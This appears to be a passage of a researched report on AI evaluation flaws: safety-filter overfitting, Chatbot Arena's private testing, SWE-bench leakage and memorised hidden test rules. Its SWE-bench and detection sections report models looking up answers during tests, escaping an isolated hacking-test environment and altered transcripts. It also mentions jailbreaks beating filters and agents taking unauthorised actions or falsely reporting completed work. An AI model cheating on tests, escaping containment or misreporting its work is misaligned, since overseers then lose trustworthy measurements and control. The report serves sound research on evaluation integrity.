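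Górski and colleagues found a similar problem in their own work. They had first adjusted the cut-offs for their own filter only, and it scored higher than a rival, Bielik Guard, on F1 averaged over five kinds of harm. When they tuned the cut-offs for both filters on the same data, that lead disappeared, though a small lead in pooled F1 remained. On four other public tests, which neither group had used to choose its model, each filter scored higher on two.

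### Public prompts in the training data

Developers need many examples to train a filter, and public AI safety tests are a convenient source. According to *TRACE* (2026), a filter called Octopus was trained on 200,000 samples from S-Eval, a public benchmark for AI safety. Several larger companies used in-house data, which outsiders can't check for test prompts.

The overlap between training data and public tests varies greatly where researchers have checked it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared a safety-training corpus with several public tests. The corpus contained 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, but only 2 of the 520 in AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. Górski and colleagues found 899 of the 900 prompts from a Polish test in their own training data and stopped using that test for evaluation.

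### Nine filters on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 written for the study. The filters included Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma, NVIDIA's Nemotron and Meta's LlamaGuard.

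The table shows the nine filters for which Young reports separate scores on public and new prompts. A score is the share of prompts classified correctly. The last two columns estimate the share of harmful prompts each filter caught, based on Young's overall rates. The estimates are ranges because Young doesn't report how each filter did on the few harmless prompts in the new set.

| Filter | Public score | New score | Fall in points | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
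|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
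| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Chance in the choice of new prompts can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop in score. The standard error of its new score is √(0.338 × 0.662 / 145), or 3.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 42%. The drop is about 14 times its own standard error.

### Overfitting or harder prompts

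Some of the falls in the table come from a change in the mix of prompts. The public set had about 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set had 135 and 10. A filter that blocked nothing would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a fall of 32 points with no change in its behaviour. The change in mix accounts for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's fall, since that filter caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. But Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the public set and only about a third in the new one, so the change in mix doesn't account for its fall.

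The new prompts were also worded differently and were probably harder. Young describes the public prompts as openly harmful and the new ones as requiring more attention to context. Many people would consider some of the new prompts harmless, such as one from a group of borderline cases that asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. The filters let through 88% of the prompts in that group, and Young counted these as misses.

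Comparing how far several filters' scores fell helps to separate difficulty from overfitting, because all the filters faced the same new prompts. If those prompts were equally hard for every filter, filters with similar public scores should fall by similar amounts. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B started only 6 points below Qwen3Guard but fell 19 points less, and shared difficulty can't explain that gap. Either shared difficulty or overfitting to the same public collections could explain the 38 points that both filters lost, because overfitting common to all the filters cancels out in this comparison. The weakest filters are less informative here, because the score of a filter that already misses most of the public prompts can't fall much further.

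The extra 19 points might not be overfitting either, because a change in the type of prompt can hurt one filter more than another. In Fomin's tests, LlamaGuard caught 97% of plain harmful requests but only 29% of jailbreak prompts. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, meant for borderline requests, could also matter. Young describes how the scoring program read "safe" and "unsafe" answers but doesn't mention this third label. If the program counted "controversial" as safe, some of Qwen3Guard's misses came from that scoring choice.

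Young suggests contamination as a possible cause but accepts that the gap can't prove it, and recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalise. But a small fall in score is a poor reason to choose a filter unless its rates of misses and false alarms on new prompts are also acceptable. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest fall, 6.5 points, but it caught about half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. A coin flip's score would not fall at all on average, and a filter that blocked everything would score 93% on the new set, far above all nine filters.

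### Holding out whole collections

In the main experiment, which deals with difficulty more directly, Fomin combined 18 public collections containing 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the internal activity of four language models. Fomin tested the classifiers first on randomly held-out prompts from all the collections, and then on each whole collection after training on the other 17.

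For the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones was 0.996 with random held-out prompts and 0.912 with whole collections held out. Across the four models, this drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. The main classifier scored 0.997 on the official test sets that some collections had, so testing on new prompts from collections used in training did not reveal the drop.

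The test prompts come from the same collection whether or not the classifier trained on other prompts from it, so their difficulty is about the same. On one collection, accuracy was 94.5% with that training and 69.1% without it. On another, it was 97.9% with and 96.7% without. A filter's accuracy can therefore depend heavily on training with prompts from a particular collection, even if none of the test prompts were in the training data.

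One reason scores fall on held-out collections may be that each collection has a recognisable style. A separate classifier could tell which collection a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and many collections are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a filter can often classify a prompt correctly by recognising its source. But holding out a collection also removes useful examples of the attacks it contains, which may explain some of the fall. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 shortcuts identified in one classifier barely changed its score, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap. The results also come from experimental classifiers, so they don't show how much any filter in Young's comparison overfitted.

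### Near-copies in AdvBench

A large collection can contain much less information than its size suggests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) converted each AdvBench prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the prompts were on a scale where 1 means identical. More than 45% of the 520 prompts had a near-copy with a similarity of at least 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equal-sized sample from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Merging prompts with a similarity above 0.9 reduced AdvBench to 207 prompts, while all 200 prompts in HarmBench, another popular collection, remained.

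Near-copies of a request add little information because a filter that blocks one version will probably block the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction. If n prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation r, the test has an effective sample size of about n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent prompts. Suppose a test has 500 prompts, with ten versions of each of 50 requests, and a filter blocks half of the prompts.

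| Correlation within a group | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as good as 500 distinct prompts) | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 0.1 | 263 | 3.1 points |
| 0.5 | 91 | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 points |

If all 500 prompts were near-copies of a single request, and their results had a correlation of 0.9, they would provide about as much information as 1.1 distinct prompts. The test would show little more than whether the filter blocks that one request. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a group with perfectly correlated results counts as a single observation. If a filter treated near-copies alike, the 520 prompts in AdvBench would count as at most 207.

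Near-copies also increase the gain from tuning. A developer who fixes one failure that appears in ten versions gains 1.9 percentage points on a 520-prompt test. Splitting such a collection at random doesn't produce a fresh half, because copies of the same request end up in both halves. Collections can also overlap. StrongREJECT, a later test of 313 prompts, took 25 of them from AdvBench, so good results on both are not fully independent evidence.

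The same correction applies to Young's 145 new prompts, which fall into nine categories of about 16 on average. If results within a category had a correlation of only 0.1, the set would give as much information as about 58 independent prompts, and the margin of error on Qwen3Guard's new score would grow from about 8 points to 12. The drop in its score would still be far too large to be chance, but Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B's 13-point lead over it on the new prompts would no longer be clear. Even these margins are rough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated tests with grouped questions and found that the usual formulas gave unreliable intervals, and that only a method that explicitly modelled the groups was accurate at every sample size tried.

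### A matched set of new prompts

The new prompts would measure overfitting cleanly only if they matched the public ones in everything except whether developers had seen them. They would need the same proportion of harmless prompts, kinds of harm, labelling rules and difficulty. Matching the difficulty of an existing set is hard, as the attempt to recreate ImageNet showed. It is easier to write one large pool of prompts and divide it at random before anyone tunes on it, as Kaggle does with its test items.

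*AILuminate* (2025) describes a chatbot safety test with a practice set and a confidential official set, each containing 12,000 prompts drawn from the same pool. A gap of more than a point or two between a system's scores on the two sets would suggest overfitting to the practice set. MLCommons, the industry consortium that created the test, also holds prompts in reserve to replace official ones and to check for overfitting later. MLCommons (2026) plans to recheck the balance of topics and difficulty whenever it replaces prompts, and to record who wrote each prompt and why.

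A matched test of filters could be much smaller. Measuring a score near 34% to within 3 points takes about 950 distinct prompts. Near-copies would have to stay on the same side of the split, and each developer would have to fix its filter's instructions, mode and cut-off before the final test. Researchers would also need prompts from other writers to find out whether a filter depends on the style of one source, though the two sources may again differ in difficulty.

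Confidential prompts can also leak during testing, because a tester who sends them to a company's service reveals them to the company. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a Google DeepMind trial that uses a secure computing environment to hide the prompts from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. Testers can avoid the leak with open filters, such as those in Young's comparison, by running them on their own computers. However, outsiders can't inspect secret questions, and the organisation running the test may have commercial ties to the companies it rates. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping the questions private but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so.

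### Opponents who react

Even a perfectly matched test only measures how a filter handles prompts that were not tailored to it. Defences rated on fixed sets of prompts have often done much worse once testers tailored their prompts to the defences. Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which such testers got past twelve recent defences.

Fresh data can't rule this out, because a filter with a high average score can still have exceptions for an opponent to find. A filter that catches 99% of 12,000 harmful prompts misses 120 of them, and an opponent may need only one. *AILuminate* acknowledges that its prompts represent naive users and users with a basic knowledge of AI safety, but not experts who adjust to feedback. Fomin likewise warns that a filter can do well on unfamiliar collections and still fail against attacks designed to evade it.

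Developers of rival filters may be making two claims. If they claim that one filter catches more of the harmful requests in a given population, fresh prompts from that population can show whether this is true. If they claim that one filter is harder to defeat, they need testers who can see how each filter responds and spend the same time and effort on both. The two tests could rank the filters differently.

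## Private trials and published scores on Chatbot Arena

Fresh questions don't prevent selection effects if developers can choose which results the public sees. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, collects new questions every day, so nobody can tune to a fixed list. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies had tested many unreleased models there and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. The operators, who later renamed the site LMArena and then Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, disputing several of the paper's figures.

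### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site calls this a battle. A plain win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates every model's strength from all the battles together. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that A beats B is:

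P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If model A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C, A is rated 100 points above B and 200 above C, because a 100-point gap corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. The rating formula then predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. A 10-point lead corresponds to winning only 51.4% of battles.

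Luck also affects ratings, because they depend on which visitors vote and what they ask. Singh and colleagues calculate that the rating of a model with n votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 347 / √n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

### Counting private variants

Companies can enter an unreleased model under a code name. The site's operators leave these models' battles out of the data they publish, so Singh and colleagues collected their own. From January to March 2025, their program ran about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, and asked the models to identify themselves. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the survey should not have affected the ratings.

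On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that process images, and none from academic laboratories. A model's answer about its identity is imperfect evidence. Some of the Meta attributions rest on a single answer, and several of the operators' own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. But LMArena doesn't dispute the counts in its reply. It argues that large companies submit more models because they develop more.

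Meta ran its tests just before releasing its Llama 4 models. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 private variants and then made one public, which ranked second. Meta's entry also differed from the model that people could download. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. They promised to add the downloadable version and tighten their rules.

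### How much publishing the best variant adds

Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose variants have an average rating of 1,200. The company tests up to 50 of them privately and publishes only the best. With 20 variants, the published rating was about 50 points higher than with no private testing. (A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which doesn't fit this result.)

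In March 2025, they also tried private testing on the live site, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since the gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error if these are 95% intervals. But a company that always published the higher of two such ratings would gain about 6 points on average through selection alone, without improving its model.

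Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models scored between them. This gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it may partly reflect a real difference. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "extreme ends", and comparing extremes would make the gap look more significant than it is.

LMArena objected mainly to the simulation. In a short technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it wrote that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It ran its own simulation with identical variants, set up using real Arena data, and reported that publishing the best of 50 added only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. It said this advantage would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

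The two sides disagree less than it appears from these figures. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues also consider 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, and they calculate an advantage of 17.7 points. They use the √(2 ln k) approximation. The exact factor gives 14.3 points, only about 3 more than the operators found. Most of the remaining disagreement is about real differences between variants.

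### Better models and inflated ratings

The dispute is about both whether the chosen variant is better than the others and whether its published rating is higher than its true rating. The calculations below separate these questions for a company that tests 20 variants and publishes the one with the highest score. They assume either that the variants are identical or that their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the value Singh and colleagues use as an example.

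| Real spread among variants | Votes per variant | Winner's lead over the average variant | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20.5 | 0 | 20.5 |
| None | 3,000 | 11.8 | 0 | 11.8 |
| 20 points | 1,000 | 42.6 | 32.7 | 9.9 |
| 20 points | 3,000 | 39.2 | 35.6 | 3.6 |

When the variants really differ and each has 3,000 votes, about nine-tenths of the winner's lead is real and the rest is luck. Singh and colleagues call the whole lead a bias and write that it would remain even with unlimited votes. Chatbot Arena's operators are right that only the luck inflates the rating, and that new votes remove it. They also argue that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Users benefit if a company releases a variant that people prefer. In another post, LMArena describes private testing as a way for developers to learn what to release.

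The ranking can still mislead people about which company builds better models. Suppose company A's variants average 1,200 and company B's average 1,220. If A tests 20 variants with a real spread of 20 points and B enters one chosen without testing, A's published model will have an expected true rating of about 1,236. A's model probably deserves its higher place, even though B is better at building models. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar case in which the weaker family of models came out ahead. Willison objected that the operators' first response didn't address this problem. He argued that if companies can withdraw low-scoring variants without publishing their scores, the public loses useful evidence about how well those companies build models.

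If the private votes remain in the rating, new votes also reduce the luck only gradually, and an equal number would halve it. Some new votes are on repeated questions, too. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 prompts sent to Cohere's models and found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

### Unequal access to data and training on it

Private testing also gives companies data. A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model and can use those prompts in later training. Developers whose models are hosted by someone else may have to rely on public data or request 20% of the data on their models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

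Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its models had fought. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each took part in about 34% of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka's model.

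LMArena objected that open models account for 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Much of this disagreement comes from the definition of an open model, since the paper's two categories of open models add up to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that large companies often have several of them.

To estimate the benefit of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

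| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The 112% gain in the paper's abstract is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, a rise of 26.4 percentage points. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but this correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of prompt.

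Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain is specific to Arena. MMLU is weak evidence for this, because better conversational answers might not raise a model's score on a multiple-choice exam. A better check would use human votes on conversations from people who don't visit Arena.

### The rules in 2026

LMArena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. By the time it published *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and evaluated more than 400 public ones. But it also promised to state explicitly in its policy that developers could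 test several variants, which suggests this had not been clear enough before.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every private score permanently and limit how many variants a company could test, suggesting three at a time. The operators adopted neither proposal. They first planned to mark a rating as provisional only if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. On 18 September 2025 they introduced a broader rule, recorded in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, that labels the rating of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes.

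Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test and will publish the score. A developer that wants an early listing for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which addresses the problem with Meta's Llama 4 entry. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site listed only 47 as retired.

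A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the rules on private testing. It doesn't limit the number of variants or require developers to publish how many they tried. It also doesn't specify how many new votes remove the preliminary label, or whether the private votes then stop counting.

### Unpublished trials in safety research

Most safety benchmarks can't correct lucky scores the way Arena can, because they have fixed questions and no stream of new votes. If a developer picks the best of 20 variants and runs it again on the same questions, much of the same luck comes back. Without fresh data, readers need to know how many variants the developer tried and how each one scored. The count alone is not enough, because in the table of 20 variants above, luck adds either 3.6 or 11.8 points after 3,000 votes, depending on how much the variants really differ.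 Readers can't estimate the correction if a paper gives one score and doesn't mention other trials.

Some safety papers disclose enough about their tuning for readers to estimate how much chance inflated the best score. Dorna and colleagues reported 27 tuning trials for each unlearning method but listed only 20 settings for two of the methods. This discrepancy hardly matters. If the errors are independent, chance is expected to inflate the best of 27 scores by only about 0.13 standard errors more than the best of 20.

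Disclosure can also strengthen a negative result. Sun reported that the best of seven DoLa settings did no better than the unmodified model, which is stronger evidence against a large gain than the same result from a single setting.

Readers can completely undo the selection for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard filter, because the technical report gives the average for each mode alongside the higher headline figure.

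The same questions now apply to Arena's safety rankings. In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions with real users. It measures failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports of completed work. If a developer tested 20 variants privately and released the one with the fewest failures, users might well get a safer model. But if the other 19 often deleted files without permission, their results would be important evidence that the developer's training method doesn't reliably produce safe models.

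## The leak of SWE-bench Verified into training data

A full record of private trials lets readers correct for luck, but it doesn't help if a model learned the test's answers during training. The best-documented case of this is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks on which AI companies reported their programming progress. OpenAI built the set with the creators of the original SWE-bench and released it in August 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the tasks or their solutions from memory.

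### What the test measures

Each task is based on a problem that a user reported in one of 12 public Python projects and a developer then fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, and the other checks that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

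Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, and OpenAI discarded 68% of those for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI wanted a better test partly for safety reasons. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking severe risks from its models, covered the risk that a model could act autonomously. The ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the "Medium" level of that risk, and SWE-bench was one of several tests for it. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks already.

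### OpenAI's 2026 audit

By early 2026, the best score was 80.9%, only 6 points higher than six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded a detail that the description didn't mention. One set of tests, for example, looked for a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

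The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly and the rest were sound, a model with no leaked knowledge could score at most about 84%.

These faults also helped to expose the leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter, edit_only, that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in six months. The model may have solved some of them by guessing well, and memory may also have helped on fair tasks, so 6.2 points is only a rough estimate of how much the leakage raised its score.

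OpenAI then looked for memorised answers in GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It did the following for every task:

1. Give GPT-5 the task's ID, description, original fix and tests.
2. Let GPT-5 question the target model for 15 turns, changing its approach in light of the answers.
3. Have another model rate how much the target revealed about the task after each turn.
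4. In the strongest cases, check that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

All three models revealed details of some tasks, but the published examples are not equally strong evidence of a leak. Gemini received only a task's ID and wrote out the problem and the exact line that fixed it, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized the task. Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines from the project's existing code. A model could know them from ordinary training on that code, which the task supplies anyway. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix after a hint that would have let a good programmer guess most of it. The post gives one example per model and no rates, so it doesn't show how many of the 500 tasks had leaked.

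OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reported that human reviewers judged 34.1% of the test's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a mostly automatic review flagged 27.4%. The best score on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

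A model that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 65.9% by the human count, so at least 14 points of the top score came from broken tasks. The main fault in 9.4% of tasks was that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete repair, which makes a task easier. The remaining 5 points or so probably came from guessing or remembering unstated details. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reached a similar conclusion after finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable as written.

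### Five kinds of leakage

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five types of leak, ordered so that the main remedy for each type does not fix the next.

| Type | What reaches the model | Remedy | Remedy that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, whether copied, paraphrased or translated | Keep the test private, or remove its items from training data | |
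| Derivative | The material from which someone wrote the item | Control the sources, or write items that combine several | Keeping the test private |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | Ask about outcomes still unknown when training ended | Controlling the sources |
| Distributional | A pattern that many items share | Change names and numbers, or generate new items, and compare scores | Writing new items after training ended |
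| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Remove answers from the test environment, isolate it and review transcripts | Every remedy applied to training data |

Paraphrased test items count as direct leakage, but they are harder to remove than exact copies because filters usually search for identical runs of words. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on such paraphrases raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level.

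A leak of solutions or hidden grading rules is direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it, and derivative otherwise. Much of the SWE-bench Verified leak is derivative, because the fixes and tests were on public websites before anyone made a benchmark from them.

In acquired leakage, a model finds the answer during a run rather than remembering it from training. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that the software environments supplied with SWE-bench Pro can still contain later versions of a project, so a model can read the real fix with an ordinary command. According to Angulo and colleagues, blocking access to those versions lowers scores. The research group Epoch AI labels the older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, "Flawed". Its *SWE-bench Verified* page says that Epoch AI deletes the later versions and cuts off network access before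 each run.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found models looking up walkthroughs for hacking exercises and newer code for programming tasks. It has too many transcripts to read by hand, so it uses language models to search them for cheating. Neither isolation nor transcripts are fully reliable. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models broke out of their isolated environment during a hacking test. Investigators found that the transcripts had been altered.

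Whether a model acquired answers depends on the run, so a benchmark's creators can't guarantee that later scores are clean. Angulo and colleagues want each published score to include a statement on all five types of leakage, and they accept "unknown" as an entry because outsiders can't inspect most training data. None of the 38 evaluation documents they reviewed covered all five. Their two outside coders often disagreed about whether acquired leakage applied to a document, so the categories still need clearer rules.

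### Detection and negative results

The most direct check is to search the training data for test items, but companies seldom publish that data, so outsiders usually have to infer leakage from a model's behaviour. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reveal a SWE-bench problem piece by piece, without the code, and grade what the model recalls: nothing useful, the files involved, the logic of the fix, or the text of the fix or its tests.

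Weaker evidence of a leak needs a comparison group. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but up to 53% on files from outside it. Much of the 76% could therefore be informed guessing. The paper proposes giving a model the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that remembered answers stay the same while reasoned ones vary. But some bugs have only one natural fix, so a model could reach the same answer by reasoning every time.

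Tests that found little leakage have been misleading before. As *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) recounts, SWE-bench's creators argued that leakage was limited because a task's difficulty didn't depend on its date. That check could catch a model trained on only the older tasks, but not one trained on all of them, because difficulty would still not depend on date.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a later programming benchmark, includes a check for memorised solutions. Both of the check's measures were well below what memorisation would produce, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove the test is uncontaminated. A model may reproduce the logic of a memorised fix in different words. *SWE Atlas* also reports that Anthropic removed problems showing signs of memorisation from its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Removing them can correct only for the leaks that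 the screening detects.

A positive result from a leak probe can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe recovers a leaked answer 30% of the time and wrongly reports a leak 1% of the time. A positive result is then 30 times as likely if the task leaked as if it did not, which raises the probability of a leak from 50% to 97%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.99, or 0.71, and lowers the probability only from 50% to 41%.

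### Altered tasks and recited tests

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examines recently released models in three ways. The first uses MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase file names. Among Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

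The altered tasks may simply be harder. If each change added one requirement that a model meets about 82% of the time, regardless of what else it gets right, both drops would follow without any leakage. The paper reports no check on difficulty. Researchers could give both versions to human programmers, or to a model trained before DeepSWE existed, and see whether they also do worse on the altered one. Leakage is also less likely here than on SWE-bench because DeepSWE's creators wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, as Epoch AI notes. The paper treats the drop as a sign of tuning to the benchmark, not of leaked items.

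Difficulty can't explain the second finding, which concerns hidden grading rules. In a report that the paper cites, Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 reproduced rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 still followed the original rule.

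*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated part of this work on Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving 63 tasks, the newer model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 and its predecessor on 1. When the researchers started each model's reasoning for it and asked it to list its instructions, the newer model stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and its predecessor on 6. On a task about harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, the newer model listed all four vocal ranges used by the hidden tests, which the instructions did not give. Some of these cases may be good guesses, since singers' ranges are fairly standard, and the automatic judge that counted them may have made mistakes. But guessing alone would not explain why the newer model did this so much more often, or why it kept to a rule that the task contradicted.

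The third finding, which is the clearest evidence of leakage, concerns base models. Developers have trained these models on large amounts of text but not yet taught them to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out the test questions that came next, in order, with their answers and even a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the original.

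| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | GSM8K items leaked | OpenBookQA items leaked | Average on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

HumanEval tests programming, GSM8K school mathematics and OpenBookQA elementary science. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, drops from first to last among the four models when its leaked items count as wrong. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE might have answered many of those items correctly without having seen them. In the published figures, ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K overall and about 86% on the items it did not recite. On OpenBookQA, it scored 98.6% overall and 97% on the items it did not recite.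 If those items were unseen and as hard as the recited ones, leakage added only about 5 points on GSM8K and 1 point on OpenBookQA. But the probe can't show that they were unseen, so ERNIE's real standing remains unknown.

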